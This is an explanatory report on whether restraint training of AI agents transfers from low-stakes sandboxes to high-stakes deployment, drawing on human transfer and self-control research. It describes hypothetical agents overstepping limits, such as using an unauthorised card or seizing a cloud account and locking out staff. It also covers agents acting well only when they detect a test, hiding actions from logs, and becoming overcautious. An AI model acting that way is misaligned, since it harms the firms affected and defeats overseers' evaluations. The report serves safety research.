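# What research on training people in restraint predicts for training AI agents

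## What transfer means and how restraint is measured

One proposal for making AI agents safe is to train them in restraint. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing the web, writing and running code, sending messages and spending money. Restraint means not taking an available action that would benefit the agent but is forbidden, harmful or beyond its authority. Trainers set up opportunities to take such actions, reward the agent for not taking them, and rely on the habit to hold later, when the opportunity is real and much larger. Psychologists, ethics teachers and police academies have long tried something similar with people, and some have later measured whether it worked.

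Suppose a company trains an agent to write market reports in a sandbox, a computer system sealed off from the outside world. A data set that would help costs $15, and the browser has a working payment card stored in it, but nobody has given the agent permission to use the card. The trainers mark the run down if the agent buys the data, and reward it if it asks first or writes the report without the data. After several thousand runs, the agent hardly ever buys the data. A year later, the same agent is maintaining software for a real firm and finds an administrator's password in a log file. With the password, it could take control of the cloud account through which the firm rents all its computers and storage, remove every limit on its own work, and lock out the staff. Nobody has given it permission to do that either. Will the agent that learned not to use the card also leave the password alone?

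Training an agent on real cloud accounts would answer the question but is far too risky, because trainers can only correct mistakes that the agent makes, and a single mistake might put a firm out of business. Mistakes on a mock account do no harm, but then the stakes (how much the choice can help or harm the agent or others) aren't real either. An agent capable enough to be dangerous may well be capable enough to notice this, and it might learn only how to behave around mock accounts. AI researchers similarly say that nobody can safely train in the settings where safety matters most, so behaviour learned at low stakes has to carry over to high stakes. Psychologists call this carry-over "transfer".

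### Near and far transfer

Transfer is an effect of learning in one task or setting on behaviour in another. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* (LaFollette, Frank and colleagues, 2026) defines it more fully as the extent to which people maintain what they acquired in training, or adapt it appropriately, when features of the context change. Adapting matters for restraint because an agent that came out of the sandbox refusing every purchase, including the invoices its employer had told it to pay, would have carried over the wrong lesson. According to a text from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, psychologists use the term negative transfer when earlier learning makes someone worse at a second task.

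Transfer is near when the new task or setting closely resembles the training, and far when the two share little on the surface. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, give the example of studying algebra. Getting better at geometry as a result would be near transfer, and getting better at Chinese would be far transfer. They admit that some cases are ambiguous but think most are easy to classify.

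If an agent that has learned to leave the $15 data set alone also leaves a $20 font licence alone, that is plainly near transfer. The cloud account in the running example is harder to classify, because it falls under the same rule (don't use access that nobody gave you) but looks like nothing in the training. Whether leaving it alone counts as near or far transfer depends on what "resemble" refers to, and researchers have not agreed on this. LaFollette and colleagues point out that "context" often means the physical surroundings in research on memory, the constraints of the task in research on movement skills, and the similarity of the materials in research on education. Such differences help explain why, as *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes, some researchers find very little evidence of transfer and others see it everywhere, provided one knows where to look.

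### Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions

The psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci thought much of this disagreement came from comparing unlike things. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), they replaced the single scale from near to far with nine dimensions, and a test can be close to the training or far from it on each one. *The trouble with transfer* (Didau, 2016), a teacher's account of the scheme, sorts the dimensions into three about what the learner carries over and six about the context.

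The first of the three is the learned skill, which may be a narrow routine or a general principle. The agent in the sandbox may have learned "don't press Buy when the card is a stored one" or "don't use access that nobody gave you". Both produce the same behaviour in the sandbox, but only the general principle covers the password. The second is how performance changes. A learner may become faster or more accurate, or may do the task in a different way, and restraint is a change of this last kind. The third is what the test demands of memory. Some tests only require the learner to carry out the trained act on cue, while others require the learner to notice, unprompted, that the occasion calls for it. The log file is a test of the latter kind, because nothing labels it as a temptation.

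According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a paper on a memory course for older adults, Barnett and Ceci also proposed that transfer is most likely when the learner goes from a deep general principle to a superficial specific task, when the old and new tasks have similar requirements, and when the new task puts little load on memory. On this view, transfer in the cloud account case is more likely if the agent learned the principle than if it learned the routine.

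The remaining six dimensions describe the distance between the two settings. The everyday cases in the table come from Sieck's *How to Promote Transfer of Learning*.

| Dimension of context | Everyday case | From the sandbox to the cloud account |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Critical thinking practised on a literary essay, then needed in science or history | From buying data to administering computers |
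| Physical context (place) | Studying at home, then sitting the test in a classroom | From a sealed test system to a firm's live servers |
| Temporal context (time) | Solving the same problem a week or a year later | From the training runs to a year afterwards |
| Functional context | From a school task to an everyday activity | From an exercise that exists for the score to work that a firm relies on |
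| Social context | Learning in a group, then working alone | From trainers who score every run to a job that perhaps nobody is watching |
| Modality | Solving the equation of a parabola, then drawing it | From clicking through a web page to typing commands |

The transfer is far on all six dimensions, though they don't mean quite the same thing for a program as for a person. Time differs most clearly. Little and Bjork (2026), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, a review of research on learning, stress that the interval between study and final test matters a great deal for human learners, because people forget in between. A language model does not forget just because time passes. Its behaviour may still differ a year later, but because its developer has trained it further or because the current task has filled its context window with other things.

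Barnett and Ceci concluded from their scheme that estimating a single effect size for all far transfer is misguided. Gobet and Sala argue that researchers should test whether different kinds of training produce different effects, rather than assume so because the programmes look different. The two positions are less opposed than they sound. An average across many studies is informative if their results differ no more than chance would produce, but otherwise it hides real differences between them.

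### The size of the stakes

None of the nine dimensions is the size of the stakes. Functional context comes closest, since moving from an exercise to real work usually raises the stakes, but it is a difference of purpose, not of amount. If the price and value of the sandbox agent's data set rose from $15 to $15 million while the subject, place, day, purpose, company and web page stayed the same, Barnett and Ceci's scheme would class this as the nearest kind of transfer. Yet the safety proposal depends on this very step.

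Leaving out stakes made sense for a taxonomy of research that deals mostly with knowledge and thinking skills, where a learner who can use what she has learned seldom has a reason not to. A pupil who knows how to work out the area of a floor gains nothing by getting it wrong, even when a lot of money depends on the answer. Restraint is different because the agent has to pass up whatever it could gain, so the larger the gain, the more it gives up by doing what it was trained to do. Any use of the taxonomy for restraint therefore needs to include stakes, preferably as two dimensions, because the gain to whoever breaks the rule can be large when the harm to everybody else is small, or the reverse. The password example involves both gain and harm, whereas a forged expense claim may bring the forger a fair sum and do little harm that anyone would notice.

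The effect of high stakes is also hard to isolate in practice, because in real life they usually come with unfamiliar places, time pressure and different people. If a study changes all of these together and a trained person fails to show restraint, researchers can't tell which change caused the failure.

### Knowing, being able and wanting

A course in restraint could teach a person the rule, make her able to follow it under pressure, or make her want to follow it when breaking it would benefit her. Writers on workplace training similarly distinguish between the transfer of knowledge, skills and attitudes.

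An accountant who steals from a client usually knows that it is theft and may be calm while doing it, but he lacks the motivation to be honest. A police officer who fires too early in a dark stairwell may know the law on force and sincerely want to obey it, but act out of fear and haste. LaFollette and colleagues treat stress as one of the conditions that may affect transfer, and it matters mostly for failures like the officer's.

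The same division works for the agent, if "wanting" is shorthand for what the agent reliably chooses when every option is open to it, with no claim about an inner life. The agent knows the rule if, when asked, it answers that using the stored card would be unauthorised. It is able to follow the rule if it still does so four hundred steps into a job, when the instruction is far back in its context and error messages are piling up. It wants to follow the rule if it leaves the password alone even after working out what the password is worth and that nobody would find out if it used it.

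A refusal in the sandbox is consistent with all three possibilities. It is also consistent with a fourth, that the agent has recognised it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behaves well only during the test. The accountant's problem is the one the safety proposal most needs to solve, and a course that only teaches people the rules, or only helps them stay calm, may not address it.

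### Measures, from quiz to court record

How much we can learn about restraint from a study depends on what it measured at the end. Donald Kirkpatrick's model, which *The Learning Transfer of Dementia Training Program Participants* describes as the most widely used one in corporate training, has four levels: how trainees liked the course, what they learned, how their behaviour changed, and what results followed from that change. Transfer is the third level. Many evaluations stop before it, understandably, since a questionnaire costs much less than watching people at work.

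Five kinds of measure matter for restraint, and they differ widely in how closely they resemble real conduct. Knowledge tests resemble it least. They measure whether someone can state the rule, which people who break the rule can also do. Answers to written cases are a little closer. For example, a trainee reads about a colleague who pads his expenses and writes what she would do. This takes judgement, but she gives up nothing by giving the honourable answer.

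Simulators add action and some pressure. An officer in front of a video screen has to decide within a second or so whether to fire, and his pulse is fast when he does. But he knows that nobody will die. So a simulator measures fairly well whether he is able to hold back, but poorly whether he would want to if he stood to lose something by it.

In an unannounced test, the person does not know they are being tested. A stranger hired by the researchers makes an offer, or a cashier hands over too much change, and an observer records what the person does. Psychologists call this an in situ assessment. The counterpart for AI models is the honeypot evaluation, a staged temptation designed to seem real to the model. Of the measures researchers can control, unannounced tests come closest to real conduct, but researchers can't reasonably stage temptations with very high stakes. They are limited to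 smaller ones, such as a wallet left on a bench.

Official records, such as complaints, disciplinary findings and convictions, come closest to measuring real behaviour because they concern things people did when the stakes were real. But they are very incomplete, since they contain only what somebody noticed, reported and wrote down. A course that taught officers to report one another could raise the number of recorded offences while the true number fell. The equivalent for an AI agent would be the logs of its work for actual customers, which would also be incomplete if the agent hid what it had done.

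### Effect sizes and what inflates them

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit. The effect size, written *d* or *g* (*g* includes a small correction for small samples), is the difference between the averages of the trained and the untrained group, divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average:

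*d* = (average of trained group − average of untrained group) / standard deviation

Suppose that each person in a study meets 20 staged temptations over a term. Those who took a course in restraint decline 14 on average, the others decline 12, and the standard deviation is 4. The effect size is then *d* = (14 − 12) / 4 = 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person does better than about 69% of the untrained. A teacher would be pleased with that. But the trained group still gives in to 6 of the 20 temptations on average, and the effect size does not show these failures, which are what matter with a powerful AI agent.

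Part of the 0.5 may come from the attention people get on a course, their expectation that they will improve, and their often correct guesses about what the researchers hope to see. An active control group is a comparison group that receives other training of the same length, such as first aid, so that attention and expectation are matched. If the first-aid group declined 13.5 temptations on average, the content of the restraint course would account for half a refusal, and *d* would drop to about 0.13. Experiments on language models need the same precaution. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, can change a model's behaviour whatever the examples are about, so a model fine-tuned on restraint should be compared with one fine-tuned on the same number of examples of something else.

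Chance alone can make the results of small studies differ and appear to follow a pattern. Gobet and Sala retell a demonstration from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, in which a computer generated the results of 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. It drew every correlation (a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1) at random around one true value, 0.33, with an average of 40 people per study, and assigned the sizes of the organisations at random as well. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of the 30 were statistically significant. The link was significant in 83% of the studies in large organisations but only 50% of those in small ones, even though size had no effect. In the same way, a few small trials could suggest that a course works for recruits but not for veterans when the difference is due to chance.

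If the 11 studies without a significant result had not been published, the average of the published ones would be above 0.33, even though no researcher had been dishonest. This is publication bias, the inflation of average results that arises when studies finding no effect go unpublished. It can even make a useless course look effective. At the usual significance threshold, about five in every hundred trials of such a course will appear to show a benefit, and if journals publish only those five, all the published evidence will favor the course. Meta-analysts, who pool many studies and give the larger ones more weight, try to estimate what is missing and adjust for it. Researchers can guard against the bias better by publicly registering their hypotheses before they see the data, as LaFollette and colleagues did.

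## Laboratory experiments on the transfer of skills and principles

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, two American psychologists, tested the belief that hard study strengthens general faculties such as attention, memory and judgement, and found little to support it. Around 1900, many schools taught Latin and geometry partly because teachers believed that pupils could use these stronger faculties on anything. If the teachers had been right, training in restraint would be fairly simple. Every exercise would strengthen a single faculty of restraint, so an agent that had practised restraint with a stored payment card could also use it with an administrator's password.

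### Shared elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested people on several tasks, trained them on a different one until they had clearly improved, and then repeated the tests. In one experiment people practised marking every printed word that contained both an *e* and an *s*. In another they guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After a thousand or more guesses they had become good at this, but with one exception they improved less on other shapes than on rectangles like those they had practised on. Some people did not improve on the tests at all.

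The skill was uneven even within the range of the training. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41, and half that for an area of 42. Each figure came from only ten guesses, so a single difference like this could be chance. But Thorndike and Woodworth calculated the odds for six such series and could rule out chance in four.

They concluded that practice at one task probably improves another only where the two share identical elements. An element can be a piece of knowledge. For example, someone who knows what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can compare a triangle with it. An element can also be a habit of thought, which explains the exception. One person had noticed that they tended to guess too low and got used to correcting for it, which helped with every shape.

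Thorndike and Woodworth meant their conclusion to apply widely. Their examples of mental functions include spelling, chess playing and morality, although they ran no experiment on morality. On their account, restraint is a collection of habits of holding back in particular situations, not a general faculty. The agent's refusal to buy the data set would carry over to the password only if its training had tied the refusal to something present in both situations, such as the lack of permission. A refusal tied to the Buy button would not carry over, because the password situation has no such button.

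A weakness of the account is that trainers can't use it to tell in advance which element a learner has picked up. A defender of the theory can explain any result afterwards, by finding a shared element if transfer occurred or by saying the element was missing if it didn't.

### A taught principle

The psychologist Charles Judd thought that people could transfer something more general than a habit. In *The Relation of Special Training to General Intelligence* (1908), he described an experiment in which two groups of schoolboys threw small darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so a boy who aims where the target appears to be will miss. Judd explained this to one group beforehand but not to the other.

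At first the target lay under twelve inches of water, and the two groups did equally well, so knowing the theory was no substitute for practice. Then Judd reduced the depth to four inches. The boys who knew about refraction adjusted quickly, while those who had only practised kept missing because the correction they had learned at twelve inches was now too large.

Judd gave hardly any figures, so the size of the difference is unknown. Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated the experiment in 1941 with air rifles and found a modest advantage for the boys who had learned the principle.

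Thorndike could reply that the principle is itself an element shared by the two depths. In that sense the theories are compatible, but they give trainers different advice. A trainer who follows Thorndike makes the exercise as similar as possible to the later situation, whereas one who follows Judd explains why the answer is correct. Trainers of AI agents can make an exercise more realistic only until it would become dangerous. Beyond that point, they have to explain the principle and hope that it transfers.

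Judd's test was easy in that the boys didn't have to work out for themselves that refraction was relevant. Both the lesson and the test were about aiming at things under water.

### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, removed this advantage. They used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The best-known solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

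Before trying the puzzle, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they have mines that a large force would set off. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at once. The puzzle has the same solution, with rays in place of soldiers.

Some students also got a hint that a story they had read might help with the problem. They weren't told how it might help or, in the version with three stories, which one it was.

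| What students had before the puzzle | Hint? | Share who proposed converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 8% of 50 |
| The general's story, which they could reread | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Three memorised stories, one of them the general's | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| Three memorised stories, one of them the general's | No | 20% of 15 |
| The general's story alone, memorised | No | 41% of 17 |

The two groups with three stories had the same knowledge, and each remembered about three quarters of the 43 statements in the general's story. The hint, a single sentence of instructions, raised the solution rate from 20% to 92%. Even the 20% may be too high, because it represents three students, two of whom gave only part of the solution and said they had not thought of using the stories. Of the 15 students without the hint, 12 said that using the stories had never occurred to them.

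These groups are too small for the exact percentages to be reliable, but the gap appeared repeatedly. Pedone (2001) reviews this work and a second set of experiments from 1983, and reports that about 10% of people found the solution without a story, about 30% with one, and roughly another 50% once they had the hint. So most people who failed had the knowledge they needed and could apply it, but did not think of it. In *Reviving inert knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) report that people in the wider research usually apply an earlier case well to a new problem once they have it in mind, but often fail to recall it in a new context.

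This comparison matters for testing AI agents. Suppose an agent's instructions say "never use credentials that nobody gave you", and the tester then leaves a password in a log file. The instruction serves the same purpose as Gick and Holyoak's hint, so a good result shows only that the agent can apply the rule right after a reminder. The test doesn't show whether the agent would apply the rule without one, as it would need to if it came across the password while maintaining a firm's software.

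Students who read the general's story also proposed fewer solutions of other kinds, an average of 1.2 compared with 2.1 for students without a story. A good example apparently makes people less likely to consider alternatives. That is harmless in this puzzle but might do harm when the example fits the new case badly.

### Comparing examples

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tested whether making a lesson more abstract helps people think of it when they need it. Using a single story, they had some people summarise it, told others the underlying principle, and gave others a diagram of it. According to Needham and Begg (1991), people still rarely applied the principle to the radiation problem unprompted, even after the experimenter had stated it outright. This limits Judd's result, because telling people a principle helps when they already know it is relevant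 but does much less to help them notice that it is.

People who read two stories with the same solution but different settings used it on the radiation problem more often than people who read one, both before the hint and in total. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) also report that people who better described what the stories had in common were more likely to solve the problem. This is probably because someone who has read one story remembers generals and fortresses, and doesn't think of them when the subject is a tumour. If the other story is about putting out a fire, the two have little in common except the method, so a person who compares them will remember the method.

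In later experiments by Catrambone and Holyoak, which Needham and Begg summarise, three stories worked better than one only if people made specific comparisons between them.

The benefit may also be fragile. Needham and Begg describe an experiment by Spencer and Weisberg (1986) in which people read two stories, and then a different experimenter gave them the radiation problem in a different ink and typeface. These changes had no bearing on the problem, but spontaneous transfer disappeared. Some of the success in the earlier experiments may have come from people guessing that two tasks belonged together because the same person handed them out on the same kind of paper. Similarly, an AI agent trained and tested in a sandbox with the same file names and style of instructions could pass the test partly because it recognised the sandbox.

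### Varied practice

Mixing different problems during practice usually makes people perform worse while they practise and better later. Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor tested this in *The shuffling of mathematics problems improves learning* (2007). They taught college students to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids, each with its own formula. One group learned a formula and practised it several times before moving on to the next. The other group learned all four formulas and then did the same problems in a mixed order.

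During practice, the students who worked on one formula at a time got 89% of the problems right, and those with the mixed order got 60%. On a test a week later, the one-formula group scored 20% and the mixed group scored 63%. The experiment was small, but the difference is very large, and it is the opposite of what a teacher watching the practice sessions would have expected.

A student who has just learned the formula for a wedge and is given a page of wedge problems doesn't have to choose a formula. Mixed practice makes her choose one for every problem, and choosing is much of the difficulty on the test. Gick and Holyoak's students had the same difficulty when they weren't given the hint. A sandbox in which every run contains a payment card and a tempting purchase is like the page of wedge problems. The agent might learn to refuse almost perfectly without having to work out whether a situation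 calls for refusal. A better curriculum would hide different kinds of temptation among many ordinary tasks, including purchases the agent is supposed to make, though trainers should expect this to cause more mistakes during training.

Rohrer and Taylor tested the same four solids that the students had practised, but the safety proposal requires variety to help with cases outside the range of the training. In *Distant transfer in coincident timing as a function of variability of practice* (1984), John Catalano and Brian Kleiner had people press a button at the moment a moving light would reach a target. Some practised at a single speed and others at a mixture of 5, 7, 9 and 11 miles per hour. All of them then took a test at 1, 3, 13 and 15 miles per hour, which nobody had practised. The people with mixed practice had been less accurate in training but were more accurate at the new speeds.

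This is encouraging, and training pilots on varied emergencies relies on the same idea. But 15 miles per hour is only about a third faster than 11, while going from a $15 data set to a $15 million one multiplies the stakes by a million. Experiments on timing a light can't show whether varied training would help with an increase that large.

### Training general abilities

People in these experiments learned something specific, such as a formula or a way to split a force. A much larger body of research pursued the Latin teachers' goal of improving general abilities, and tried to do so directly. Much of it trains working memory, the small store that lets a person keep a phone number in mind while dialling it. Reasoning and schoolwork both depend on working memory, so if exercise strengthened it, people should get better at both.

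*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled this research in a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the averages of existing meta-analyses and estimates how much they differ beyond what chance would produce. It included 1,555 effect sizes from 332 samples, with 21,968 people in all. Four of its ten sets of data covered working-memory training, for children with and without learning disabilities, adults and older adults. The others covered video games, music lessons, chess, and games that combine mental and physical exercise.

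Sala and colleagues defined near transfer as improvement on memory tests after working-memory training, and far transfer as improvement on tests of other abilities, such as reasoning, speed or language. They kept only studies with active control groups, to remove placebo effects, and adjusted the averages for publication bias. The table gives the effect sizes (*g*) they found.

| Studies and corrections | Near transfer, working-memory training | Far transfer, all programmes |
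|---|---|---|
| All studies, no correction | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remained after both corrections, but far transfer disappeared. The near transfer was much larger in typically developing children (0.49) than in adults (0.14). The remaining differences between the ten sets were no larger than chance would produce, so there was no sign that some kinds of training, such as chess, work better than others, such as video games. Sala and colleagues doubt that even the near transfer reflects better memory. They think people probably just got better at a certain kind of memory test, which is close to what Thorndike would have said.

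The figure is exactly zero partly because of their method. When a first test for publication bias gave no sign of a real effect, they generally chose the corrected estimate nearest to zero, and they admit that choosing between estimates is partly arbitrary. The choice makes little practical difference, because the figure for studies with active control groups was only 0.04 before that correction.

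Their conclusion is more open to dispute. They call the lack of far transfer an invariant of human cognition, but the studies they pooled covered only a few kinds of programme and measured effects immediately after training. Those programmes mostly exercised an ability without teaching a principle that applied to the tests. The results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that exercise strengthens a general mental faculty, but not against the findings from Judd's boys or from the people who compared two stories.

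The sharpest reply has been about music. In 2020 Sala and his colleague Fernand Gobet published a separate meta-analysis of music lessons, covering 54 studies and nearly 7,000 children. They found an average benefit of 0.18 for thinking and schoolwork, which fell to 0.06, not distinguishable from zero, in studies with active control groups. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) reanalysed the same data and argued that many of those comparisons were unfair. In some studies the control group had practised working with the sounds of speech, and both groups were then tested on that skill. The music group therefore needed far transfer to do well, while the control group needed only near transfer. A difference of zero would then mean that music lessons had helped as much as direct training.

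Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such comparisons, along with studies that had not tested the children beforehand and a few extreme results. The average effect of music was then 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.33. They add that the second-order meta-analysis should be reexamined, because it includes earlier music data with the same flaw.

Their complaint about the unfair comparisons is a good one, but it doesn't settle the matter. The 0.23 combines studies with and without active control groups, so the attention that children got in their music lessons may account for part of it. Bigand and Tillmann found no significant difference between the two kinds of study, but that is weak evidence that no difference exists. Even if the whole effect is real, it is small. The average child with music lessons would do better than about 59% of the children without them, compared with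 50% if the lessons had no effect. The effect also concerns only one of the ten sets of studies, and the other nine don't support the hope that practice in one thing makes people better at everything.

### Ability without temptation

The researchers in these experiments measured what people were able to do, and could take for granted that everyone was trying to succeed. Students gained nothing by failing to think of the general's story, and the boys aiming at the target wanted to hit it.

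That assumption fails for restraint. Following the rule means giving something up, so a person has a motive not to look for the rule, or to decide that the present case is different. An agent rewarded for finished work is in a similar position. Whenever it remembers the rule and stops, it risks a lower score, unless its trainers would have caught the violation. Failures to notice that a rule applies could therefore be more common when restraint is required than in puzzles about tumours, and might become more common as the reward for breaking the rule grows. None of these experiments tested this, because none offered participants a reward for doing the wrong thing.

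Even perfect retrieval of a principle would not ensure that an agent follows it. Comparing examples and mixing up practice may help an agent recognise that using the password is the same kind of act as using the payment card, but an accountant who wants the money can recognise theft and still steal. Some psychologists have proposed that people give in to temptation mainly because their self-control is weak, and that regular practice strengthens it, much as the Latin teachers believed that practice strengthened attention and memory.

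## Trials of practising self-control

The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his collaborators developed this idea into the strength model of self-control. They proposed that every act of self-control draws on a single general capacity, whether someone is holding back an angry reply, ignoring a distraction or leaving a cake alone. In their model, this capacity tires with use and grows stronger with regular exercise, like a muscle. The temporary tiring, called ego depletion, makes a person who has just resisted one temptation more likely to give in to the next. After some weeks of exercise, the person can resist stronger impulses or hold out for longer.

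If the model is right, what people practise hardly matters. Friese, Frankenbach and colleagues (2017), in *Does self-control training improve self-control?*, give the example of someone who has failed at so many diets that any new one brings back the feeling of failure. He could practise self-control on something unrelated and emotionally neutral, and then find it easier to eat less. This would be far transfer, for which the pooled studies of memory training, music and chess gave no good evidence.

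### Two weeks of small exercises

In a typical trial, people spend two weeks using their non-dominant hand to brush their teeth and move the computer mouse, or sitting up straight, or avoiding slang. Each exercise makes them override a habit, but nobody teaches them a technique for doing so. Researchers then compare them with an untrained group on something they didn't practise, such as how long they can stand physical discomfort, how they react to an insult or whether they quit smoking.

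Muraven, a collaborator of Baumeister's, ran one of the more careful trials, reported in *Building self-control strength* (2010). He randomly assigned 92 adults to one of four exercises. Two required self-control: eating as few sweets as possible, and squeezing a handgrip for as long as possible twice a day. The other two were doing maths problems and keeping a diary of one's own acts of self-control. Participants said these took just as much effort, but they gave them little to resist. Muraven led all four groups to believe that the practice would build their self-control.

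He tested them before and after with the stop-signal task, in which people press a left or right button depending on where a square appears, but must not press either if they hear a tone. The table shows how many times out of 64 tones they pressed anyway.

| Exercise | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding sweets | 27.6 | 20.8 |
| Handgrip | 25.4 | 21.5 |
| Maths problems | 24.7 | 25.3 |
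| Diary of self-control | 22.9 | 23.8 |

The diary group believed as firmly as the two trained groups that the exercise was helping, yet did not improve, so expectation alone probably doesn't explain the gains. But the trial was small, with about 23 people per group, and the two groups that improved had started out worst, so some of their gain may just be a drift back towards the average. At the end they made about 3.4 fewer errors than the others, roughly a third of a standard deviation, and even the sweets group still pressed on about a third of the tones. Nobody gained anything by pressing, so the task measures whether people can stop when they already want to.

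### The average over 33 trials

A 2010 meta-analysis estimated the effect of such training at *d* = 1.07, which would make it one of the most effective treatments in psychology. Three of its nine studies had unclear methods and extremely large effects, in one case more than eight standard deviations. Friese and colleagues assembled a much larger set of 33 studies, ten of them unpublished, with 158 effect sizes and 2,616 people, mostly students. They included only randomised trials that measured self-control in a different domain from the one trained and, with one exception, at least a day after the training ended.

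The average effect was *g* = 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.42. Smaller studies tended to have larger effects, which is what publication bias would produce, so Friese and colleagues corrected the average in two ways. The first method estimates which weak or negative results are missing and fills them in. This added four studies and lowered the average to 0.24. The second fits a line relating each study's effect to its imprecision, then uses the line to estimate the effect in a perfectly precise study. This estimate was 0.13, not reliably different from zero. Nobody knows which correction is more accurate. In the imaginary course with 20 staged temptations and a standard deviation of 4, an effect between 0.13 and 0.24 would mean that each person refused about half to one more temptation on average.

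The average also hides large differences between kinds of study.

| Comparison | Effect sizes (*g*) | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive control group / active control group | 0.43 / 0.23 | Not quite |
| Proponent of the strength model among the authors / none | 0.51 / 0.22 | Yes |
| Published / unpublished | 0.37 / 0.13 | Not quite |
| Outcome measured after a tiring task / without one | 0.60 / 0.21 | Yes |
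| Soon after training / at a later follow-up | 0.31 / 0.18 | No |

The model's proponents may be better at running this kind of training or biased towards it, or their critics may be biased against it. The data fit all three explanations. The figure of 0.23 for active control groups is probably still too high an estimate of the effect of the practice itself, because few of those groups did anything that closely matched the training. Friese and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say that overriding impulses is what makes the training work, if it works.

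The effect of 0.60 favours the model most, since if training strengthens self-control like a muscle, the benefit should show when self-control is tired. But those measurements were among the less precise, where inflated effects are most likely.

Joanne Beames, Timothy Schofield and Thomas Denson pooled 29 experiments at about the same time and found an average effect of 0.36. Beames and Denson are more hopeful than Friese's group in their summary of the work for the International Society for Research on Aggression, *Is Practicing Self-Control the Key to Reducing Aggression?* They stress that publication bias does not account for the whole effect, and that training can reach "many spheres" of self-control. The two analyses share many studies, so their similar averages do not independently confirm the effect. They also disagree less than their tone suggests, since an effect of 0.13 is also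 above zero.

Beames and Denson knew of only two experiments on aggression. Controlling aggression is closer to what this report means by restraint than squeezing a handgrip is. In one experiment, people who had trained for two weeks were less inclined to hurt a romantic partner who provoked them. In the other, the researchers insulted participants about a speech they had given and then let them retaliate with blasts of noise. Training reduced the retaliation, but only among people with an aggressive disposition.

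### Six weeks without an effect

Miles, Sheeran and colleagues (2016), in *Does Self-Control Improve With Practice?*, tried to remove the weaknesses of the earlier trials. They recruited students at a British university, and 174 finished. One group used their non-dominant hand for everyday activities. Another did computer tasks that required them to suppress automatic responses, including the stop-signal task. An active control group solved maths and language problems, and a fourth group only filled in a weekly questionnaire. The training lasted six weeks, three times as long as usual, and participants completed 28 or 29 of the 30 sessions on average. The researchers called the training "brain training" and never mentioned self-control, so the students had less reason to expect an improvement.

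They then looked for effects almost everywhere the model would predict them. They offered the students chocolate, supposedly for a study of consumer decisions, and recorded how much they ate. They tested whether the students took advice less readily from Asian people than from white people. They asked about 27 good and bad habits, from studying to binge drinking, and had the students keep a week-long diary of what they ate, drank, spent and did with their time. The trained students did no better on any of these measures. Yet the wrong-hand group believed, more than any other group, that their self-control had improved, which suggests how earlier trials that relied on self-reports could have found benefits.

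A result like this can mean that the training does nothing or that the trial was too small to detect its effect. To tell these apart, Miles and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor was 0.23 for the old estimate of 1.07 compared with no effect, meaning that the data were about four times as probable if training had no effect on ego depletion. It was 0.93 for a small effect of 0.17, which another reanalysis had suggested, so the data could not distinguish a small effect from none. A trial would need 429 people in each group to do so reliably. The result is therefore evidence against the large effect but not the small one, and it is compatible with Friese's corrected averages.

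They also failed to find ego depletion. Students squeezed a handgrip for longer after four demanding tasks than before them. Other research also casts doubt on this half of the strength model. Carter and McCullough found very strong signs of publication bias in the studies behind the usual estimate of depletion, and some researchers think the true effect is zero. *Is Ego Depletion Real?* (Friese, Loschelder and colleagues, 2018) examines the dispute. If self-control doesn't tire with use as a muscle does, there is less reason to expect practice to strengthen it.

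### Stopping at a signal

Another line of research has people practise the simplest form of restraint, which is holding back an action they are ready to take when a signal appears. They do this thousands of times, usually in a computer game. Early trials with children were somewhat encouraging. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Wesley says*, had 15 children play a version of Simon Says for a week. Compared with 15 others who played ordinary physical games, they got better at withholding a key press on a computer, but not at a different test of suppressing automatic responses. In a six-week trial, *Examining Mechanisms of Childhood Cognitive Control*, children who practised stopping improved on several tests of cognitive control, while children who practised speed did not.

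The largest test, reported in *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children's brains* (Ganesan, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), involved 235 children aged 6 to 13. Two groups played the same games, with the same stories and pictures, for eight weeks. When a certain signal appeared, one group had to stop and the other had to respond.

The children who practised stopping got better at it. On a very similar task they stopped successfully 62% of the time, up from 56%, and a year later they still managed 61%, while the other group was back at 56%. But they also became about 60 milliseconds slower to respond when there was no signal to stop, as if they were waiting to see whether one would come. They hesitated in the same way on other tests of cognitive control, without making fewer errors. Training could similarly make an AI agent slower or more reluctant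 to do anything, without making it better at telling which actions it should refuse.

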